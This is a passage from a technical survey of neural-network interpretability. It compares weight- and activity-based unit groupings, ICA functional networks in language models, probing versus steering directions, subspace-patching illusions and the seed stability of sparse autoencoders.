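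CIFAR-10 is the exception. When Hod and colleagues clustered each layer separately, the visualisation score was 2.67 for activity groups and 1.00 for weight groups, and random groups would score about 1.00. The test may favour activity groups, because units whose activations rise and fall together are easy to excite with one image. Both the squared correlation and the visualisation score ignore the sign of a unit's response. Redundancy could also contribute, since they trained these networks with dropout. They doubt that redundancy explains their results in general, because activity-based clustering should be better at finding redundant units, yet its groups were not reliably more important or coherent.

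A high F also doesn't mean that the typical group is important, because F gives most weight to groups that rank far above their random counterparts. For the weight-based groups in the CIFAR-10 networks, F was 1.50 for the accuracy drop, but their average effect was smaller than that of random groups. The method therefore found some unusually important groups among many unimportant ones.

These tests compare each partition with random groups, not with the other partition, so two partitions can score equally well and still group different units together. In the four-unit network, ablating h₁ and h₂ removes x₁ from both outputs, while ablating h₁ and h₃ removes everything from y₁ and leaves y₂ unchanged. The total squared error is 2 in both cases, so an ablation test based on total error would rate {1, 2} and {1, 3} as equally important, even though they come from partitions with no pair of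 units in common. Measuring the error in each output separately would distinguish them.

Hod and colleagues measured damage separately for each class, and also how confidently the network classified the constructed images. Neither test showed much specialisation by class. The main exception was again CIFAR-10, where F for the unevenness of damage across classes was 2.12 for weight-based groups from the whole network and only 0.97 for activity-based ones. On CIFAR-10, then, the two kinds of group evidently differed in how they affected the output.

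The appendices vary the number of groups and the regularisation but don't compare the membership of the two partitions. The closest thing they contain to such a comparison is a demonstration on images of two half-width digits side by side, where the network has to give the last digit of their sum. With all four clustering methods, almost every group in the first hidden layer responded mainly to one half of the image. Weights and activity do seem to support the same broad division here, but this is an easy case. Because first-layer units connect directly to the pixels and the two digits vary independently, a unit's incoming weights largely determine which other units it correlates with, and this need not hold in deeper layers.

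Separation in the wiring doesn't ensure separation in function either. According to Lange and colleagues, Béna and Goodman (2021) found that modules can fail to process information separately even when the connections between them are extremely sparse. The paper's title, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, points to its other finding, that specialisation can emerge when connections are sparse enough. A clear division in the weights is therefore only a hypothesis about function. One reason is that a few connections may be enough to carry the information that two modules need to share. Lange and colleagues give the example of vision, where knowing what an object is helps to locate it, and knowing where it is helps to identify it.

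### Functional networks in language models

Recent work on language models has returned to activity, borrowing its methods from brain imaging. Neuroscientists call a set of brain regions that are active together a *functional network*, and they often find such sets with *independent component analysis* (ICA). This treats a table of recordings X as a mixture of hidden signals,

X = AS,

and looks for signals S that are as statistically independent as possible. The mixing table A gives the strength of each unit's part in each signal, and researchers keep the units with the strongest parts. Unlike clustering, this allows a unit to belong to several groups or to none.

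In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied ICA to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. Their units were the outputs of the feedforward part of every layer, which gave 9,216 units in GPT-2. They derived ten template networks from 100 texts analysed together, then looked for similar networks in other texts analysed one at a time. They counted two networks as similar if their Jaccard index exceeded 0.2, a threshold based on visual resemblance and experience with brain images.

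Across four kinds of text, the ten templates had 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and 19 in ChatGLM3-6B, the largest model. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components from a short text are too few to reveal them. The counts fit equally well with the groups being less stable in larger models. Deciding between the two explanations would take longer texts and more components.

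They also tested the functional networks by masking their units. GPT-2 fine-tuned on news classification had an accuracy of 86.1%. Masking one network of 36 units lowered this to 57.5%, and masking another of 21 units lowered it to 66.4%. But masking the largest of the ten, with 72 units, left accuracy at 84.7%, and masking most of the others gave results within two percentage points of that. Masking a random 15% of all units gave 84.9%. In the reverse experiment, keeping only 1,281 units from a finer decomposition and masking the rest preserved almost all of the original accuracy.

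So some of these groups contain units that GPT-2 needs, but this doesn't show that the units work as a group. ICA may pick out units with unusually large or variable activations, and masking these might do more damage than masking random ones. A better control would be random units with similarly large and variable activations. In the other two models, masking all ten networks reduced accuracy to zero on several tasks, including one with only two possible answers. A model that had only lost the relevant ability would still guess correctly about half the time, so zero accuracy suggests that the models stopped producing usable answers, which Liu and colleagues also describe. Their main experiments don't compare the networks with the weights.

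Activity-based groups can be useful without being functional parts. In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) used such groups as a fingerprint to detect whether one language model derives from another. They extracted 64 functional networks from each model using ten texts, averaged the activity of each network's units at every word position, and correlated each network in one model with each network in the other. The fingerprint score is the highest of the 4,096 average correlations.

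The known ancestry of the models provides a test of this method. LLaMA2-7B scored 0.95 with its own chat version, and the chat version scored 0.83 with a relative trained on a further 700 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It scored only 0.30 and 0.21 with two models of the same architecture that other developers had trained from scratch. CKA was less dependable across families. It gave 0.79 for Qwen2.5-7B and the unrelated LLaMA3-8B, almost the same as for Qwen2.5-7B and its predecessor, while the fingerprint scores for these pairs were 0.38 and 0.58. The gap between related and unrelated models can be narrow, however. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.46 with a smaller model from its own family, below the 0.5 that the paper treats as a strong correlation.

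The score uses only the best match, so it measures whether two models share at least one pattern of activity over the text and reveals little about the other 63 networks. The match persists when the units are reordered, as it should in any comparison of activity patterns, and in most cases when half the parameters are removed. These alterations test whether someone could disguise a copied model. A fingerprint doesn't require the units in a functional network to have similar weights or effects, so the alterations don't test for that.

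The most extensive of these maps groups the latents of sparse autoencoders instead of units. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers recorded latents from Gemma2-2B and two other models on tasks covering 45 capabilities. For the Gemma models, they discarded latents active in fewer than 3% of samples, so the map leaves out rare features. They then grouped the rest into *parcels*, a term from brain mapping, by minimising

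1 − cos(z, μ) + 0.01 × (average distance in layers),

where z is a latent's pattern of responses and μ is the average pattern of the parcel. The second term gently discourages parcels that are spread over distant layers. The researchers settled on 270 parcels by combining a measure of clustering quality with a language model's ratings of how well the parcels could be described and how little they overlapped.

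Sun and colleagues found that texts that strongly activated the same parcel were more alike than texts from different parcels, with average similarities of 0.64 and 0.43. Written descriptions of the parcels helped to predict which would be active on new data, and matched parcels in different models responded more similarly than random pairs did. Adding all of a parcel's latents to the model's activations tended to shift the output towards the parcel's description. Suppressing parcels linked to a capability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated ones. This last comparison is not fully independent, because the researchers had chosen the linked parcels partly by the effects of similar interventions.

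NeuroCogMap also maps the connections between parcels. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Sun and colleagues measure the link from an earlier latent to a later one by the cosine similarity between the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction, then average these values for each pair of parcels. The link is strong if the earlier latent adds a direction that activates the later one. But both directions come from the sparse autoencoders, so the calculation leaves out the language model's own attention and feedforward weights. They compute the connections after forming the parcels, and use them to interpret how parcels interact rather than to group latents.

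NeuroCogMap is therefore an upstream grouping with downstream tests that act on whole parcels. In the four-unit network, removing h₁ alone affects only y₁, and removing h₂ alone affects only y₂. Removing both together damages both outputs, so a test of the pair alone might suggest that it forms a functional part. To find out whether the latents in a parcel have similar effects, researchers would have to steer them individually and check whether their effects resemble one another more than they resemble those of latents from other parcels.

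## Finding the units or directions that carry a concept

Clustering divides a layer into groups without specifying in advance what the groups should represent. Researchers can also start with a concept, such as "noun" or "true statement", and look for it in the network. Four procedures do this in different ways.

A *linear probe* learns one weight per unit so that the weighted sum of a layer's activations predicts whether the concept is present. These weights define a direction. The *mean difference* is also a direction but needs no training. It is Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, the layer's average activations on inputs with the concept minus its average activations on inputs without it. A *unit ranking* scores each unit, either separately or by its weight in a probe, and returns the highest-scoring units. An *intervention* changes a unit or a direction and checks whether the output changes as it would if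 the concept had changed. The first three methods use only activations and labels, so they can't show whether the rest of the network uses the units or directions they find.

### Two units with the same information

Suppose units a and b are exact copies that both activate at 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. All pairs of probe weights that add up to 2 then give the same score on any given input, so the choice between them depends only on the penalty on large weights. *Lasso* probes penalize the weights' absolute values (an L1 penalty), and *ridge* probes penalize their squares (an L2 penalty).

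| Weights on a and b | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

Ridge splits the weight evenly between a and b. Lasso penalizes every split without negative weights equally, so incidental details of the computation determine which one it returns. With no penalty, weights of 1,000 and −998 would fit just as well. If b's activations were 10% larger, lasso would put all the weight on b (1.82), while ridge would still use both units (0.90 and 1.00). A new sample of inputs on which a happened to be slightly more active would move all of lasso's weight to a.

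The mean difference is 2 for both units, so ranking them by it would produce a tie. But if a's outgoing weights are all zero, ablating a does not change the output, and only b affects it. The other three methods could not detect this difference.

### A vote among six rankings

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared six methods of ranking units by their relevance to linguistic categories such as parts of speech. It tested them on BERT and two related language models, each with 12 layers of 768 units. Nobody knows which units are the correct ones, so rankings are usually tested by training a new classifier on the selected units. This is a poor test because, in BERT, 30 randomly chosen units predicted parts of speech with 81% accuracy and 100 reached 92%. The test also favours rankings that are themselves derived from classifiers.

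Fan and colleagues therefore use two scores to measure how well the methods agree. The first is a method's average Jaccard overlap with the other five. For the second, they combine the methods' rankings into one, giving more weight to units near the top of each list, and measure each method's overlap with the combined ranking. The table shows both scores for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over the top 10, 30 and 50 units in layers 1, 6 and 12.

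| Method | What earns a unit a high rank | Overlap with other methods | Overlap with combined ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | A large difference between its class means | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | A large weight in a probe with L1 and L2 penalties | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | A large weight in a probe with an L1 penalty | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | A large weight in a probe with an L2 penalty | 0.177 | 0.362 |
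| IoU | High activation on the same words that have the concept | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | Improving a classifier that already uses the units ranked above it | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random choice | Nothing | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The chance formula given earlier predicts about 0.020 for random choice, so every method agrees with the others more than chance. In BERT's first layer, Probeless shared 66% of its top units with elastic net and 55% with lasso. Only the closest pairs of methods share over 60% of their rankings, though the paper's abstract states this of the methods in general.

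Ridge overlapped with other methods by at most 29%. As in the two-unit example, ridge spreads weight over correlated units, so several near-copies can fill the top of its list. Correlation may also explain why elastic net's score against the combined ranking fell from 0.544 in layer 6 to 0.391 in layer 12, while Probeless's score fell only from 0.550 to 0.515. Fan and colleagues think the last layer is difficult because its units are highly correlated.

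Fan and colleagues acknowledge that methods with nearly the same ranking can form a lobby, raising each other's scores in the vote. If an exact copy of the Gaussian method were added to the panel, the method's average overlap would rise from 0.086 to (5 × 0.086 + 1)/6 = 0.24, roughly level with the leaders, although its ranking would be no better. The actual panel has a milder version of this problem because lasso, ridge and elastic net are the same classifier with different penalties. Fan and colleagues recommend including many theoretically different methods and checking the pairwise overlaps for lobbies.

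More variety of this kind wouldn't solve the problem if all the methods shared an assumption. All six look for units whose activations track the label, and none measures a unit's effect on the output, so they could all select unit a in the example above, even though its outgoing weights are zero. Agreement is therefore evidence that a unit's activations track the concept, but not that the network uses the unit. Conversely, the Gaussian method may score low partly because it skips a unit that duplicates one it has already chosen, which would be sensible if the aim were a short list without repetition.

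### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Even methods that intervene on a network and measure the effects can disagree about location. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two such methods on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

The first, *causal tracing*, adds noise to the subject of a prompt such as "Paris is located in", which makes the model much less likely to give the right answer. It then restores the original activations in five neighbouring feedforward layers and measures how much of the right answer's lost probability this recovers. The second, an editing method called ROME, alters the weights of one feedforward layer to make the model give a chosen false answer. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects.

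The tracing effect did not predict edit success. In layer 6, where ROME normally edits, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% on average in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and the last layer, where edits often failed, probably accounts for much of the 94.7%. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left far more variance for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the editing task used the same noisy prompts as tracing itself.

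Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing finds where activations carry a fact during normal processing, while editing finds where a change can override it. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Their experiments cover short factual prompts and two models, the larger of which is GPT-J.

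### The dispute over patching a direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an intervention can succeed on a direction that the network doesn't normally use. They studied *subspace patching*, which is activation patching restricted to one or a few directions.

Their smallest example turns an input x into three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x), and then into the output

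y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

Unit h₁ is *disconnected*, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit h₂ is *dormant*, because it would affect the output but is always zero. Only h₃ carries the input's value to the output. Patching the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would not change the output. The patch along the combined direction does because it moves part of the difference in h₁ between the two inputs into h₂, which affects the output.

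Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the two-name task described earlier. They used gradient descent to find directions that, when patched, make the model behave as if the names had swapped positions. They measured success as the percentage fall in the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name on average.

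| What the patch replaces | Feedforward layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by gradient descent | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching one direction in the feedforward layer has a large effect, although replacing the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. The layer's outgoing weights cancel part of this direction, so that part has no effect on its own, but most of the direction's effect disappears without it. At least three quarters of the layer's dimensions are disconnected from the output in this way, so a probe could easily find information there that never reaches the output. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect without its disconnected part, and Makelov and colleagues confirmed that direction's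 role with further experiments.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes this interpretation. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), it argues that such effects can still be meaningful. The three-unit network shows why the question is open. Along the patched direction, the hidden activations are (x/2, x/2, 0), which contribute 2 × x/2 = x to the output. The remainder, (x/2, −x/2, x), contributes −x + x = 0. One can therefore credit the supposedly illusory direction with the whole output, while the rest of the layer contains two signals that cancel.

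Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels "dormant" and "disconnected" are artificial in the small example, but argue that a similar redescription of GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components. Their results suggest that such directions exist in every feedforward layer between two communicating components, and they find it implausible that all these layers contain meaningful signals that happen to cancel.

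*Whose Effect Is It?* agrees with Makelov and colleagues about the dormant pathway, because patching the whole state leaves the dormant part unchanged, which means the network doesn't produce the effect itself. But it points out that the validated residual direction has a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%), so a patch that outperforms replacing the whole component isn't necessarily illusory. Checking that the edit has a normal size doesn't help either, because the patch changes the activations no more than replacing all of them would.

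The illusion may also explain the results on editing facts. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style change to the weights. So an edit could succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer where the fact was never stored.

### The best detector and the best handle

Researchers often *steer* a model by adding a concept's direction to its activations. Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 indicate that the direction that best detects a concept is usually not the one that best steers the model.

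*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts for each of two layers in each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from written descriptions of SAE latents, and another language model generated most of the example texts. The detection score, AUROC, is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

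| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both uses | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE latent whose description supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the probe detect the concept equally well, but the mean difference scores more than twice as high at steering. Choosing SAE latents by how well they detect the concept greatly improves detection but makes steering slightly worse. However, detection was so easy on these texts that a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the test could hardly separate the better methods. Wu, Arora and colleagues attribute part of the poor SAE results to inaccurate descriptions of the latents.

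Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) pursued this last point in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched latents in Gemma-2-9B with tags that users had given to Stack Exchange posts, and kept the 50 best matches that passed their other filters. These latents steered about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that scored about 0.59 for this model in AxBench, but as a group they steered less well than prompting. One filter tested directly whether a latent affected the output. Removing that filter made only a modest difference, so among these latents, those that detected a concept well also tended to steer well.

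This doesn't overturn AxBench, because the concepts were different and probably easier. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels. AxBench required a latent for every concept on a fixed list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the concepts their latents matched best.

A more controlled comparison comes from Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. Instead of comparing two fixed directions, they varied one direction continuously between a probe and the mean difference:

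w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the units within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a probe that corrects for noise shared between units, and a very large λ gives the mean difference.

In another example with two units, unit c is 1 or −1 depending on the concept, plus noise, and unit d has almost the same noise but no information about the concept. Each has a variance of 1.1 within a class, and their covariance is 1. A probe can remove most of the noise by subtracting d from c. The last two columns show how far a push of length 1 moves the output if later weights use only c, or if they also subtract d from c.

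| λ | Direction (c, d) | Detection | Push if output is c | Push if output is c − d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.1, −1) | 0.999 | 0.74 | 1.41 |
| 1.1 | (2.2, −1) | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.32 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |

The probe is the better detector in both cases, but which direction steers better depends on the later weights, which the formula for w doesn't include.

Sadeghi and Becker measured both detection and steering in three instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared directions at strengths that altered predictions on neutral text equally, so that no direction could score higher just by disturbing the model more. For truthfulness and sentiment, detection was best when λ was close to the average variance of a unit, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was best when λ was about 10 to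 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference. The best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

How much this matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction had a 27% to 56% stronger effect. Much of that advantage disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for probing and steering. For a third concept, whether the model can answer a question, the probe steered almost as well as the mean difference in two of the three models.

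In at least one other kind of model, the method that detected a concept better also steered the model better. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) compares probes with single SAE latents in Boltz-1, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Probes identified helices with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.85, against 0.73 for the best latent, and they also steered more reliably. The comparison doesn't include a mean difference, so it doesn't show that probes are the best available way to steer the model.

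The choice between detection and steering can affect how similar two models appear. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between their models on neutral text and used them to transfer directions from one model to another. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the receiving model's above-chance detection performance. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect, a smaller share than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. The gap exists partly because detection scores were already close to their maximum. On a scale that corrects for this, probes still transferred better in nine of the 12 comparisons. However, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive under thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

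## Sparse dictionaries: whether the features are the same each time

Probes and rankings start from a concept that a researcher has chosen, whereas an SAE learns its features from activations alone. Which features it learns depends on how its training goes. When two SAEs are trained on the same activations, many of their features differ. They should be much the same if an SAE's features describe the network.

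### How an SAE builds its dictionary

An SAE has two parts. The *encoder* turns an activation vector h, which is one row of a representation, into a longer list z of latent activations. The *decoder* adds up the latents' directions in those amounts to approximate h:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The rows of W_enc are the latents' encoder directions, and the columns of W_dec are their decoder directions. The function σ removes negative values and sets most of the others to zero. In the original version σ is simply ReLU, and training minimises

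‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ zᵢ.

The second term is an L1 penalty on the latent activations. Researchers usually fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

*TopK* SAEs keep the k largest latent activations on each input and set the rest to zero, without a penalty. Suppose a latent's direction is at right angles to all the others and h extends a distance a along it. Under the L1 penalty, the activation z that minimises (a − z)² + αz is a − α/2, or zero if that is negative. With α = 1, distances of 3 and 0.4 become activations of 2.5 and 0, so the penalty removes the weak latent but also shrinks the strong one. TopK with k = 1 gives 3 and 0, which avoids the shrinkage, but k is the same for simple and complicated inputs. *JumpReLU* SAEs instead learn a separate threshold for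 each latent.

### Matching two dictionaries

Latents come in no particular order, so comparing two SAEs requires pairing their latents first. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

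Chance matches at a cosine threshold of 0.7 are extremely unlikely. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports that random directions in a 512-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035. But 0.7 is still a fairly loose standard for calling two features the same, because at that cosine only 49% of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

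Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on a feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed, yet the SAEs shared just 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. On Pythia, the share of unmatched latents fell slowly as they trained more SAEs. With nine, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight.

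Some of the unmatched latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description predicted its activations well. Its partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. A single training run can therefore miss features that are easy to interpret.

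Overlap fell as the dictionary grew or k increased, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same level of sparsity. Earlier studies had reported over 90% overlap on GPT-2, but for smaller dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose also learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed, so similar latents in two of its SAEs may partly reflect that shared seed.

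### Different axes for the same space

A low match rate doesn't always mean that two dictionaries contain different information. Consider a layer with four units. Dictionary A consists of the four axis vectors, (1, 0, 0, 0) and so on, with one latent for each unit. Dictionary B consists of the rows of a four-by-four Hadamard matrix, divided by 2:

(1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2.

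All eight vectors have length 1, and every cosine between a vector in A and a vector in B is 0.5 or −0.5. At a cosine threshold of 0.7, the dictionaries share no features. But they span the same space, because every activation vector can be written as a weighted sum of the vectors in A or of those in B.

Sparsity often favours one dictionary over the other. The activation vector (1, 0, 0, 0) needs one latent from A but all four from B, whose activations add up to 2 instead of 1. An SAE trained on many such vectors should therefore learn A. But suppose the layer only produces (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). Each is the sum of two vectors from A and also of two from B. A TopK SAE with k = 2 would then have zero error with either dictionary, and the seed could determine which one it learned.

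The L1 penalty is also the same for A and B here, but it is lower for a third dictionary with one latent for each of the three patterns, because the total activation falls from 2 to 1.41. The TopK error is zero for all three dictionaries. Ties like this might be one reason TopK SAEs vary more between seeds, although the example doesn't establish that.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in GPT-2. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the same layer, then counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match for each latent. About 52% of latents were *stable*, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. That is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but Gerasimov and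 colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a different model, layer and dictionary size.

Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by removing each group separately from the reconstruction, which they then put back into GPT-2. Stable latents activated on about 0.44% of word positions and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the larger unstable group had about 1.6 times as many activations in total. But stable latents also tend to activate more strongly, which probably explains some of the difference in damage.

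Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of automatically written descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of descriptions for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones.

Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in other SAEs, but the main directions of the space they occupied in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable latents in others. The size of that space weakens this evidence. Its effective dimension was 59% to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. Even a random subspace with 59% of the dimensions would capture 59% of a direction's squared length on average. Gerasimov and colleagues found better evidence by training a classifier to recognise one SAE's unstable latents from their decoder directions. The classifier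 worked almost as well on other SAEs.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial dataset whose true features they knew. It had 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but individual features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Crowding features into a small subspace is therefore enough to make latents unstable, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that crowding explains every unstable latent in a real model.

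The features in dictionaries from different models may also have a similar overall arrangement. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired latents whose activations correlated on the same text. They then applied RSA and SVCCA to the decoder directions, with each row representing a latent instead of an input. In the middle layers of several pairs of models, the scores were well above those for random pairings. However, they discarded pairs of latents that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing and kept only those that shared a keyword, which raised the scores considerably. The result therefore applies to the features that correspond best, not to whole dictionaries.

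### What the training objective changes

The choice between L1 and TopK involves more than stability. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2.

| Type of SAE | Active latents per input | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
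| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

With just over 60 active latents, the L1 SAE is far more stable than the TopK SAE but reconstructs the activations less well. It is still more stable when explained variance is nearly equal (0.856 against 0.862), but it then uses almost three times as many active latents. JumpReLU comes closer to combining stability with accurate reconstruction. It matches the best TopK reconstruction here with a third as many unstable latents and only slightly more active ones. Longer training didn't eliminate TopK's unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8% as the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens.

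All these SAEs learn to reconstruct one layer's activations, including variation that hardly affects the output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to preserve the model's output instead. They inserted each SAE's reconstruction into GPT-2 small, ran the remaining layers, and penalised any change in the next-token probabilities. They also trained a variant that had to keep the activations in later layers close to their original values. Both types, and the ordinary SAEs they were compared with, had an L1 penalty. The table compares SAEs that raised GPT-2's prediction loss by similar amounts, between about 0.12 and 0.15.

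| What the SAE has to preserve | Active latents per input | Latents in use | Similar latents across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's activations (*local*) | 69 | 26,000 | Yes |
| The output (*end-to-end*) | 28 | 22,000 | No |
| The output and later activations | 37 | 15,000 | Yes |

The end-to-end SAE needs less than half as many active latents as the local one, so many of the local SAE's latents must contribute little to the output. But the end-to-end SAE also changed the activations in later layers much more, which suggests that GPT-2 was computing nearly the same predictions in a different way. Patching carries a similar risk, because it can activate a dormant pathway. As in the linear networks discussed earlier, many different hidden activations can produce the same output, so the output alone does little to determine the dictionary. This helps to explain why the latents varied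 between seeds.

Training the SAE to preserve later activations restored the stability and kept most of the reduction in active latents. Some of the resulting latents resembled those of the local SAE, and others were very different. Two training objectives can therefore produce different dictionaries even when each is repeatable across seeds. Agreement across seeds shows that the objective constrains the result, but not that the resulting features are the ones the network uses.

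### Making dictionaries more stable

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squares of the SAE's weights. Since they fixed the length of the decoder directions, the penalty affected only the encoder. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that matched across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

Most of this increase comes from a smaller dictionary. With k = 40, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive, so the number of shared latents would have risen from at most about 330 to about 600. That is still an improvement, but proportionally much smaller than the increase in the percentage shared. The starting percentage was also unusually low compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42% on a larger Pythia model. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they did not test this.

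The penalty also appeared to double the success rate of steering, from 6.3% to 13.0%, but these rates include only latents with a valid written description. All 300 sampled latents had one without the penalty, compared with only 185 of 300 with it. If the other 115 were counted as failures, the rate with the penalty would fall to 8.0%.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates and estimated how often each latent reappeared across runs. They then initialized a new SAE of the original size with the most repeatable latents and trained it briefly. This SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one, while an SAE built from the least repeatable latents did much worse.

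High stability is partly guaranteed here, because the researchers selected latents for it. The experiment does show that this selection need not make the reconstruction worse. However, further training moved some latents towards less repeatable directions, so those directions are probably useful for reconstruction too. The method requires training several SAEs to get one, and the experiment doesn't show that a single run could achieve the same result.

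### Transcoders and the network's own units

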